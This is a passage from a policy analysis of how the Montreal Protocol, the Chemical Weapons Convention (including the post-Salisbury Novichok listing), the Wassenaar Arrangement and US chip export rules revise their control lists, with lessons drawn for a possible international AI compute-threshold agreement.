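Few countries made or used the chemicals the Protocol controlled. In 1990 it had 60 parties, which accounted for over 90% of production and consumption, so early limits could achieve a great deal without universal membership. But two large countries outside the treaty, India and China, were industrialising, and the parties thought it worth paying to bring them in. AI is at least as concentrated, with a small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, training the most capable models. That makes an agreement easier to negotiate and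 monitor, if those two states want one. The concentration may not last as algorithms improve.

Substitutes arrived partly because of the limits, so their availability is a weaker explanation than it seems. When states negotiated the Protocol, industry had no obvious replacement for CFCs and expected any it found to be expensive. Some delegations in London said that deadlines had encouraged companies to look for new chemicals, and the parties could then use adjustments to bring the deadlines forward. Some substitutes also needed limits of their own, first HCFCs and later HFCs.

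AI has no good equivalent to the substitutes for CFCs. People wanted cold food and could get it without CFCs, but the capability of a powerful AI model is often both what people want and what worries governments. Developers can substitute better algorithms for training compute, but that defeats the purpose of limiting compute. Narrower models might replace general ones for some tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and an agreement could encourage their use, but a state that wants the most capable general system would find them a poor replacement.

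There is stronger evidence that money for poorer countries helped bring them into the treaty. The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs that developing countries face in complying, and gave them ten more years to meet the limits. India's representative told the London meeting that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the amended one met many of their concerns. India and China had not yet joined the treaty, but after the parties adopted the new terms, both delegations said they would recommend joining. Those terms also included promises on technology transfer, so we cannot isolate the effect of the money.

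The funding also gives developing countries some protection against limits they cannot afford. Under the London Amendment, a developing country can report that it is unable to comply because funding or technology has fallen short. The parties must then consider its case, and they may not start non-compliance proceedings against it in the meantime. This could matter in the next few years because funding may fall short. The Protocol's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million, which is between 41% and 57% of the estimate. About half of that money was left over from earlier years.

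An AI agreement could include a fund, but it would do less than the Montreal Protocol's fund. The United States and China, whose participation matters most, would not need the money. Poorer countries might ask for access to computing power or advanced models instead of cash, and granting it could spread the technology that the agreement is meant to limit.

Trade restrictions gave non-parties a reason to join. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the original controlled substances from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it complied with the limits. The London Amendment also treats a state as a non-party for any substance whose limits it has not accepted, so a party that fails to ratify an amendment can lose its trade in those chemicals. The bans and the Multilateral Fund took effect in the same years, so it is hard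 to say how many states joined because of each.

For AI, the closest equivalent would be to refuse advanced chips to states outside the agreement. Few companies can make such chips, so losing access would hurt most countries. The threat would be much weaker against a state that controls part of the supply or can build its own chip industry. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but cannot easily stop someone from copying a trained model over the internet.

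Scientists can also check compliance with the ozone treaty by sampling the air, an advantage these explanations leave out. They have found more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can account for. In November 2026 the parties asked for further analysis and encouraged states to share their data voluntarily. The measurements have not settled who is responsible, but they revealed a problem the reports had missed. Air sampling cannot detect a secret training run, so the parties to an AI agreement would depend more on inspections, records of chips and power use, and what developers chose to report.

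## The Chemical Weapons Convention: changing the lists of chemicals

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its parties add a new chemical without ratification, and no party can opt out of the change. The convention entered into force in April 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. A Director-General heads its staff, the Technical Secretariat. All the parties meet every year in a Conference, and 41 of them sit on an Executive Council.

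### What a listing triggers

The convention's Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, such as nerve agents and mustard gas. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some peaceful uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and ink. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses on a large scale, such as phosgene. Part A of each schedule lists toxic chemicals, and part B lists precursors, the ingredients for making them.

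The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1 chemicals. A state may make, keep or use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, in amounts justified by those purposes, and may transfer them only to another party. These conditions are in the verification annex, which the Federation of American Scientists has published as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total. It must describe any new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before work begins, report each year on the facility's past and planned production, and admit inspectors. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt.

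The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The lists determine what states must report and where inspectors go.

### The procedure in Article XV

The ordinary way to amend the convention is difficult. Under Article XV, a third of the parties must first support holding an amendment conference. More than half of all parties must then vote for the amendment, with none against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it. The amendment then binds all parties, including those that abstained or stayed away.

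Paragraph 4 of the article allows a simplified procedure for changes to the annexes that concern only "matters of an administrative or technical nature". It excludes a few sensitive provisions, among them the rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand on another's territory. But it requires the parties to use the simplified procedure for every change to the Annex on Chemicals. Paragraph 5 sets out the steps:

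1. A party sends its proposal to the Director-General, who promptly passes it on to all parties and the Executive Council.
2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates its consequences and reports on them to the parties and the Council.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Council recommends adopting or rejecting it. Each party must acknowledge the recommendation within 10 days.
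4. The parties have 90 days from receiving the recommendation to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
5. If any party objects, the Conference decides at its next session.
6. The Director-General notifies the parties of an approved change. It enters into force for all of them 180 days later, unless the Council has recommended a different period or the Conference has decided on one.

The Director-General's 60 days run at the same time as the Council's 90, so an unopposed proposal that takes all the time allowed becomes binding after about 360 days (90 + 90 + 180). An objection adds the wait for the next Conference, which can last from a few weeks to most of a year.

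The fourth step is a form of tacit acceptance, which some draft AI agreements borrow. If a state objects, the Conference decides on the proposal as a matter of substance. It seeks consensus and, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. A single state's objection can therefore delay a change, but it cannot block the change or exempt that state from it.

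The Council first judges whether a change is only technical or administrative. A party that disagrees can object, and the Conference then decides both that question and the merits of the proposal. No court or expert panel reviews the classification, so a large enough majority could label an important change technical.

The drafters left little room to argue about whether a change to the lists of chemicals qualifies for the simplified procedure. The treaty applies that procedure to all such changes, even though adding a chemical to Schedule 1 can oblige a state to open a military laboratory to inspectors. In 2019 the Conference still recorded a finding that the new listings met the conditions of paragraph 4. An AI agreement could likewise put its compute threshold in a named annex and state that every change to that annex follows the simplified procedure. States would then argue about the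 scope of the procedure once, before signing, rather than each time someone proposed a new threshold.

### The similar rule in the nuclear test ban treaty

Article VII of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the same steps and periods of 60, 90, 90 and 180 days. According to an article-by-article analysis published by FAS, a party may object that the change is not technical or that it would not improve the treaty. If the Conference then approves the change by consensus or a two-thirds vote, the change binds every party, including those that voted against it.

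The simplified procedure covers less in this treaty. The parties can use it to change the rules for the worldwide network of monitoring stations, the list of those stations, the criteria for screening the events they detect, and some confidence-building measures. They cannot use it to change the rules for on-site inspections or the ban itself, which covers any nuclear explosion and contains no list or number that could go out of date.

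The FAS analysis also explains why the ordinary amendment rule is so demanding. A state can block an amendment by voting against it, or by voting for it and then not ratifying it, which gives its legislature a say. Once adopted and ratified, an amendment applies to every party, so no two parties are bound by different versions of the treaty. The same reasoning fits the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rule is nearly identical. The test ban treaty has not entered into force, so its parties have never used either procedure.

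### How the Novichok agents came onto the list

Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the convention. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) attributes this to fear of exposing intelligence sources and drawing other states' attention to a new kind of weapon. A former Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, later published the structures in a memoir. The convention's Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011 but had no information that could confirm such claims. Novichoks therefore stayed off the schedules for more than twenty years because no state proposed adding them, and the update lag does not include that time.

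On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent living in Salisbury, England, and his daughter fell ill from a Novichok nerve agent. The United Kingdom accused Russia, which denied involvement. On 30 June, the same substance poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury who had found it in a discarded perfume bottle. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

Within weeks of the attack, governments raised the idea of changing the schedules. Kelle, in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), reports that Guatemala asked the OPCW about Article XV on 4 April. Two weeks later Russia itself recommended that the Director-General draft changes to the schedules. But only a party can make a proposal, and according to Kelle, who worked at the OPCW at the time, those calling for action had not fully understood this. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted their proposal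 in October, 226 days after the attack.

The table follows their joint proposal, with dates from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

| Step | Date | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Three states submit the joint proposal | 16 October 2018 | 0 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
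| Council recommends adoption | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Russia objects | 9 April 2019 | 175 |
| Conference adopts the change | 27 November 2019 | 407 |
| Director-General notifies the parties | 10 December 2019 | 420 |
| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 600 |

The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus, but Russia disassociated itself from the decision. McLeish notes in *Use of novichok agents* that no Council member had done this before. Russia's ambassador called the proposal politically motivated and complained that it covered only two families of chemicals, although Russia had submitted over 300 pages on several hundred compounds.

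By then Russia had proposed its own package of five elements, on 29 November 2018. The first two covered small parts of the families in the joint proposal. The third was one additional Novichok compound. The fourth was carbamates, a chemically unrelated class of nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth was a group of chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks. The Secretariat found that this last group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and the Council rejected the whole package on 25 February 2019. According to Kelle, it did so by a vote.

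On 9 April Russia objected to the recommendation to adopt the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal, so both proposals went to the Conference. The right to object let Russia delay a proposal it disliked, but it also kept Russia's proposal under consideration after the Council had rejected it.

At the end of April Russia proposed talks on merging the two texts, but the three sponsors of the joint proposal insisted on separate decisions. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that Russia submitted a modified proposal in September without the fifth element. On 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. The new entries covered the sponsors' two broad families, as well as the extra compound and the carbamates that Russia wanted. With the carbamates included, the entries were no longer linked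 only to a Soviet weapons programme, which may have made them easier for Russia to accept.

Without Russia's objection, the change would have taken effect around October 2019. The objection delayed it by about eight months but could not stop a proposal that had two-thirds support. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Russia gave up the fifth element because it recognised that other states would not support it. This is somewhat better evidence than the Montreal Protocol offers that the possibility of a vote influences states, because a major power formally objected and then joined the consensus. But Russia also gained something from the bargain, and since the Conference never voted, the case does not show how Russia would have behaved after losing a vote.

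### The delay before and after a listing takes effect

Delay can also let states avoid some new duties. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish a research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok programme began. A state does not have to declare a facility for the newly listed chemicals if it dismantles it before the listing takes effect. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that demolition by June 2020 would spare Russia a declaration. Under an AI agreement with a similar waiting period, a developer could rush to finish a large training run before a lower compute threshold became binding.

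The convention sets no deadline for declaring a facility that was already working with a chemical when the chemical's listing entered into force, so the Secretariat derived one from the rules on annual declarations. It told states to declare such facilities by 2 October 2020. The first reports on past work with the newly listed chemicals were due by 31 March 2021, more than three years after the Salisbury attack. McLeish reports that the Secretariat expected no significant increase in inspections.

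States also had to bring their own laws into line. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes entered into force for Canada, almost eight months after the date for all parties under Article XV. The later date may reflect the time it took to change Canadian law. Reluctance is an unlikely reason, since Canada had sponsored the joint proposal.

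### Listing whole families of chemicals

If a schedule names one molecule, a chemist may be able to evade it by changing a few atoms. The joint proposal therefore described two families of molecules, each with a fixed core and four positions that can hold chains of carbon atoms. Each chain may have up to ten carbons, and two of the positions may hold a hydrogen atom instead.

Kelle calculates that such a description covers about 300 billion structures, counting only chains without rings. There are 879 possible chains of this kind, so each of the two positions that can also hold hydrogen has 880 options. The other two positions are on the same nitrogen atom, where the order of the chains makes no difference, so together they have 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 combinations. The total is therefore 880 × 880 × 386,760. Chains with rings add more, and if the count includes salts there is no theoretical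 limit.

Russia's versions of the same two families allowed chains of only one or two carbons, seven molecules in all. Russia objected that some of the billions of chemicals in the broad version might not be very toxic. That is probably true, but the Scientific Advisory Board had found no commercial sources or current uses for any of the families it reviewed, so listing some harmless chemicals placed little burden on industry. The burden would be greater in AI, where a broad definition could cover many ordinary commercial models along with the few that worry governments.

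The new listings soon proved too narrow. Russia's extra compound was added to Schedule 1 without its chemical relatives. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that this was a loophole and recommended adding the compound's whole family, along with a related family that the new entries also missed. In August, about ten weeks after the changes took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent. The OPCW found that the substance was on no schedule and combined features of two of the new entries, one of which was Russia's compound. That description would fit the related family that Costanzi and Koblentz had wanted to add.

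### Earlier changes, and none since 2020

The parties had used the simplified procedure twice before, both times to change the verification annex rather than the schedules. The first change eased the rules for transferring saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1, in quantities of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade, *Change to Section B of Part VI of The Annex*). It took effect on 31 October 1999, and Finland timed its new legislation for the same day (OPCW, 2000).

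The second change helped Libya, which wanted to turn a former chemical weapons plant at Rabta into a pharmaceutical factory. The Council unanimously recommended the change in mid-October 2004, according to a cable from the American ambassador, Javits, in *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*. It entered into force on 31 January 2005, according to the United Nations' *Addenda to Statements of Treaties and International Agreements*. Those three and a half months were too short for both the objection period and the usual 180 days, so the change must have had a shorter waiting period. When nobody objects and the parties are in a hurry, the procedure can be much faster than it was in the Novichok case.

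As of December 2025, the OPCW's *Download the Convention*, which lists every change made under Article XV, showed none after June 2020. The families that Costanzi and Koblentz wanted to add were therefore still missing from Schedule 1 more than five years after the attack on Navalny. The procedure has changed the schedules on only one occasion since 1997, in response to a poisoning in a party's own territory.

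### The ban on unlisted chemicals

The attack in Salisbury was illegal under the convention even though the agent was not yet on a schedule. Article II counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention" and held in types and quantities that suit those purposes. Lawyers and diplomats call this the general purpose criterion. The ban therefore depends on a chemical's intended use, so it covers new weapons as soon as they are invented.

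The European Union has treated epibatidine, a natural poison, as a chemical weapon even though it is on none of the three schedules. Navalny died in prison in February 2024, and laboratories later found epibatidine in samples from his body. In July 2026 the EU imposed sanctions on six Russian scientists and military researchers for helping to develop chemical weapons, epibatidine in particular, according to B.T.'s *EU sanktionerer personer for udvikling af gift fundet i Navalnyjs krop* (2026).

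Slow updates to the lists therefore weaken declaration and inspection but not the prohibition. This is still a serious loss, because states do not have to report facilities that work with an unlisted agent and inspectors have no routine reason to visit them. Other governments may learn of the agent only after someone has used it. Kelle points out that officials who are not chemists also tend to rely on lists, because they cannot easily judge what an unfamiliar molecule is for. Even under a broad prohibition, a state may not answer questions about a suspected violation. In October 2021 the United Kingdom and 44 other states formally questioned Russia about the 2020 poisoning of Navalny. Russia replied with lengthy documents that did not address their questions and accused four of them of misusing the convention.

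An AI agreement could include a similar general ban, for example on building any AI system intended to help make biological weapons, and use lists and thresholds only for reporting and inspection. The ban would then still apply when the lists were out of date, as the chemical ban does. This would help less with general-purpose models, because a developer with peaceful intentions can still train a model with dangerous capabilities. If the agreement instead capped training compute, the cap would itself define what was banned, and each month of delay in lowering it would allow training runs that the parties already wanted to stop.

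## The Wassenaar Arrangement: revising export control lists by consensus

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement change its export control lists in most years, and no parliament has to ratify the changes because the Arrangement is not a treaty. The 42 members include the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe, but not China. They have promised to control exports of weapons and dual-use items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the lists as "politically rather than legally binding".

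Each member of the Wassenaar Arrangement makes the final decision on the export licences it considers, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The Arrangement replaced CoCom, a committee of 17 states, most of them in NATO, that restricted exports to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. A CoCom member could veto another member's sale. *Revising Export Control Lists* reports that Russia and Ukraine claimed even more freedom than the Arrangement's other members, regarding the dual-use list as a reference list and not as a control list. States therefore give up little sovereignty by joining, which probably helped states that distrusted one another to agree on the Arrangement.

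### One year's changes to the lists

A change starts when a member government's experts, after consulting their own industry, submit a paper proposing to add, remove or reword an entry. Members considered about 288 papers in 2019, according to slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Experts Group, which is open to all members, negotiates the wording during the year and makes recommendations to the plenary, the annual meeting of all members in Vienna. The plenary usually meets in early December and adopts changes by consensus, so a single member can block a change.

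The larger members do much of the technical work. Many small countries may be represented only by a diplomat based in Vienna who also covers several other organisations there.

Under the drafting guidelines, an entry for dual-use goods should use measurements that industry already knows, set a threshold for each, and avoid controls that depend on what the buyer intends to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban, by contrast, depends on purpose. Exporters and customs officers can apply a threshold more easily than a test of purpose, but the threshold has to be updated repeatedly.

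The lists have no general expiry date, so the old text stays if members can't agree on a change. But members have added a "validity note" to a few entries, which makes the entry lapse on a set date unless they renew it. They have used these notes when they had to reword an entry urgently and had not had time to consider the effects. Three were active in 2012. A validity note reverses the effect of the veto, because a state that wants the control to end only has to refuse to renew it. An AI agreement could use the same device to tighten controls, with a compute cap that drops to a lower level on a set date unless all the parties agree to keep it where it is.

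After the plenary, each member has to change its own rules. The Arrangement's *Control Lists* page warns exporters that changes may take effect on different dates in different states. The European Commission puts the dual-use changes into a single regulation that applies directly in all 27 EU member states. Changes to the weapons list need further national steps. In France, for example, the new weapons list has to pass through several intermediate texts before it is binding, according to Expertise France, a French public agency.

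The table shows how long the EU took to publish an updated control list after each of the last three plenaries. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the publication dates for 2024 and 2025, and AEB's exporter guide *Check your material master* (2026) gives the date for 2026. Each list took effect the day after publication.

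| Plenary | EU list published | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 | 7 November 2024 | 343 |
| 4–5 December 2024 | 14 November 2025 | 344 |
| 3–4 December 2025 | 19 November 2026 | 350 |

The United States is not much faster. It put the December 2022 decisions into its regulations on 18 October 2023, about ten and a half months later, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). Negotiation before the plenary adds most of a year. A proposal that a government submitted in March would reach EU exporters about twenty months later. That is slower than most adjustments under the Montreal Protocol and about as slow as the contested Novichok listing.

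The cycle can also skip a year. In 2020 the members cancelled all their planned meetings because of the pandemic, and the 2019 lists stayed in force.

### The limit on computer performance

For decades, export control lists have set a performance level above which a computer needs a licence. This is the closest precedent for an AI compute threshold that has to be revised over time. However, the export limit applies to a machine's speed, while a compute threshold applies to the total number of calculations in a training run, which even a slow machine can reach if it runs for long enough.

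CoCom first measured computers by their "processing data rate", in bits per second. In 1991 it switched to "composite theoretical performance", which estimated how many operations a machine could perform each second, adjusted for the length of the numbers it handled. The unit was a million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). That year the United States and Japan, which made almost all supercomputers, defined a supercomputer as a machine above 195 MTOPS. They raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

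The international threshold determined only which computers were on the list. Each government chose which buyers needed a licence, and in 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers with different limits. The third tier covered about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia, and the limit for military buyers there was 2,000 MTOPS. After reports that American computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, Congress used a defense law of November 1997 to require companies to notify the government before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier. The president could raise that figure, but the change would take effect only 180 days after a report to Congress.

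The table gives the changes that followed. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in October 2000, which shortened the last two.

| President announces | New notification limit (MTOPS) | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 | January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

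Because of the 180-day wait, new limits were out of date almost as soon as they took effect. The 12,500 limit took effect in the same month that the president announced 28,000, and the 28,000 limit took effect a month after he announced 85,000. The older limits also affected ordinary products. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer released in autumn 1999, exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, so for a few months the rules treated it much like a supercomputer, a fact Apple used in its advertising.

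The limit rose 95-fold in a little over four years. Computers improved much less in that time, so part of the rise was a decision to control less. Officials had two main reasons. Chips that anyone could buy kept getting faster, and licensing a machine is pointless if the buyer can get it elsewhere. Buyers could also link many small computers, none above the limit, into one powerful system. The Arrangement's criteria for its lists allow for this. Members consider whether a good is available from non-members and whether they can control it effectively, and they can drop or narrow an entry once the item is widely available.

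Linked processors also made the old measure a poor guide to what a machine could do. In December 2005 the members replaced it with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops (WT), where a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The formula is

APP = *W*₁ × *R*₁ + *W*₂ × *R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ × *R*ₙ

where *R* is the peak speed of each processor in teraflops and *W* is a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. A computer with 1,000 vector processors of 0.1 teraflops each scores 90 WT, while one with 1,000 ordinary processors of the same speed scores 30.

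The new limit started at 0.75 WT and then rose as the old one had. It was 8 WT after the December 2013 plenary. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by an American security organisation, also records that this plenary loosened computer controls. The limit rose to 12.5 WT in 2014, 16 in 2016 and 29 in 2017, and had reached 70 by 2022. Overall, it doubled about every two and a half years.

The members could replace the measure by the same procedure they used to change the threshold, because both were part of a list entry. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could not have added a new chemical by the procedure they used to adjust limits on chemicals already covered. But the new measure, adjusted peak performance, has also become outdated. It counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long, which matter for simulating weapons or weather. Developers train AI models mostly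 with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a chip designed for AI can be extremely fast at training and still have a modest score.

Nearly all of these frequent revisions loosened the limit, so they are limited evidence that states could keep a cap on AI training up to date by consensus. If members failed to agree, the stricter old limit stayed in place, which hurt exporters, so they pressed their governments for a change. A cap meant to hold AI capability steady would have to fall instead, so a failure to agree would leave the looser old cap in place. The computer limit is better evidence for a reporting threshold, which governments might want to raise so that it keeps covering only the most advanced models.

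### The "intrusion software" entry of 2013

In the early 2010s, journalists and campaigners found that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. In response, the members added two entries to the control lists at the December 2013 plenary, one for equipment for monitoring internet traffic and one for tools connected with "intrusion software". Privacy International welcomed the entries in *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* and hoped that licensing officials would now give human rights enough weight.

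The entry defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The drafters listed the systems for creating, operating and delivering such software, and the technology for developing it. They left out the software itself because anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone would have been exporting it.

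That last part caught people the drafters had not meant to control. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes code that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and sends the code with an explanation to the company that made the program, which may be in another country. Under a literal reading of the control, the explanation was technology for developing intrusion software, and sending it needed an export licence. A discussion between colleagues in two offices of the same security company during an attack might have needed one too. The description also fitted tools used by companies that test their customers' defences by attacking them.

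The EU adopted the entry at the end of 2014 without much protest. The United States proposed its own version on 20 May 2015 and received well over 200 comments, most of them hostile. Google wrote that it might need thousands of licences, and Symantec and many independent researchers also objected. American officials first considered changing only their own rule, but by March 2016 they had accepted that the members would have to renegotiate the entry itself.

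The members did not settle the matter at their December 2016 plenary. In December 2017, four years after adopting the entry, they agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the wording from tools that operate intrusion software to tools that command or control it. The United States published a rule based on the new text in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

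Officials are supposed to consult industry before making a proposal, but the companies that usually deal with export controls make things like machine tools and radar. Security researchers had little reason to follow the Arrangement and probably heard of the entry only when their own governments began to apply it. An AI agreement would have the same problem if it listed, for example, models that can find software flaws, since the people who repair those flaws need the models too.

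The lists are not legally binding, so the United States could protect its researchers from a badly written entry by declining to apply it for eight years while negotiating a better one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would have had to comply in the meantime. The correction took longer because it required consensus, and any of the 41 members at the time could have blocked it.

### Russia's veto since 2022

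Russia has been a member from the beginning, and it has consistently vetoed additions to the lists since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (Helder, 2025). The other members cannot expel it, because that would also need consensus. *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (WorldECR, 2024) describes an analysis by an American think tank, which argued that Russia "would not vote for its own removal" and values its membership partly because it can veto proposals that might harm its economic or security interests. This fits the tendency of great powers to prefer agreements with a veto.

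Members have still agreed on some changes despite the veto. In December 2025 they revised the entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, among others. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). But they have been unable to agree on several additions in the technologies that governments care about most, such as quantum computers, equipment for making advanced chips, and some of the chips themselves. The next plenary was due in December 2026.

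Governments that wanted these controls adopted them on their own, including the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom, all within about two years. Because members had already discussed the items at a technical level in the Arrangement, these governments could base their national lists on a common draft. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of states have adopted controls on items that members had proposed and discussed in the Arrangement.

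Separate lists cause problems inside the EU, where goods move freely between member states. If one state controls an item and its neighbour does not, an exporter can send the item to the neighbour first and export it from there. More than half of the member states had additional national controls by October 2025, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The Commission wanted a single list, but EU law allowed it to add items only "in conformity with" commitments that member states had accepted in the international regimes or by ratifying treaties. On a narrow reading, this rule gave Russia an indirect veto over the EU's list.

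EU ministers had been looking for a way round this since at least 2024. In May of that year Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, welcomed their commitment to put into EU law the controls "where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU pursuing new law to adopt Wassenaar controls vetoed by Russia* (2024). They found a solution that needed no new law. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to the memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). On this reasoning, a commitment counts if some members of the Arrangement have accepted it, even if the members together never adopted it. The argument is a little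 strained, partly because Cyprus is in the EU but not in the Arrangement.

The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, it was the first to include items that the international regimes had not agreed on. The Commission numbered these items in a separate "500 series", which included quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, and some programmable chips. The Council, where the member governments sit, and the European Parliament had two months to object. The list took effect on 15 November, less than six months after the member states made their commitments.

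In September 2026 the Commission extended the series. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the additions include some advanced computing chips with one or more digital processing units, and equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking. The updated list has applied since 20 November 2026. The United Kingdom planned similar changes for about the same time. In the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026), published in October, the government said it expected to put regulations before Parliament in November and bring them into force in early December. The regulations would cover both the changes the Arrangement agreed on in 2025 and further controls on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment.

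States that share an aim can therefore work around a veto, at least when the agreement is informal and lets members do more than it requires. But the new controls bind only the governments that adopt them, so exporters in the other member states can keep selling, and the adopting governments' versions of the controls may diverge. Some of the Arrangement's influence comes from non-members that copy its lists, and they now have several lists to choose from.

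The same remedy would do much less for an AI agreement whose purpose is mutual restraint. A group of suppliers can gain from an export control without the target state's consent, because the control works by denying that state a technology. But a cap on training runs restrains the states that accept it, so if the United States and its allies adopted a lower cap without China, they would hold back only their own developers.

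The Arrangement is also a limited precedent because China is not a member. A diplomat in Vienna quoted by The Star said that China has never applied to join. All 42 members would have to consent to its admission. China has borrowed from the lists for its own export controls, but the members' procedures have never had to produce a numerical threshold that both the United States and China accepted.

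### The American chip rule of November 2026

The United States was due to publish a chip rule on 19 November 2026, the day the EU published its new list. The EU had announced the list two months earlier, after a year in which the Arrangement's members had negotiated part of it. The American rule applied from the day of publication. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by the Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, calls it an "interim final rule", which means that the agency puts it into force before taking comments. Companies have 60 days to comment.

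The rule addresses a gap in the earlier controls, under which a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. Exporters now need a licence to supply such chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing to companies based in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the agency considers it too likely that buyers there will pass the chips on.

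The rule also lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to that list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Neither Congress nor any other government has a role in the decision. By contrast, in 1999 a president who wanted to change the number for computers had to wait 180 days.

The United States has used this speed to correct its own measures. Its first limits on AI chips, in October 2022, covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed versions for China with the same processing power but slower connections. In October 2023 the United States dropped the connection speed test and added one for processing power relative to chip size. Finding and closing the gap took a year, while the Arrangement's members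 took four years to correct the intrusion software entry.

A government that can change a rule quickly can also drop it quickly, which makes it harder for companies and other states to plan. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The next administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, and never enforced it, but the text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it.

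## Treaties in which silence counts as consent

Under tacit acceptance, a change to a treaty takes effect on a set date unless enough states object first, so it binds a government that does nothing. An objection normally exempts only the state that made it, whereas a single objection can stop a change to the Wassenaar lists for everyone. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has relied on tacit acceptance for about fifty years to update its treaties.

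### Why the shipping treaties stopped waiting for acceptances

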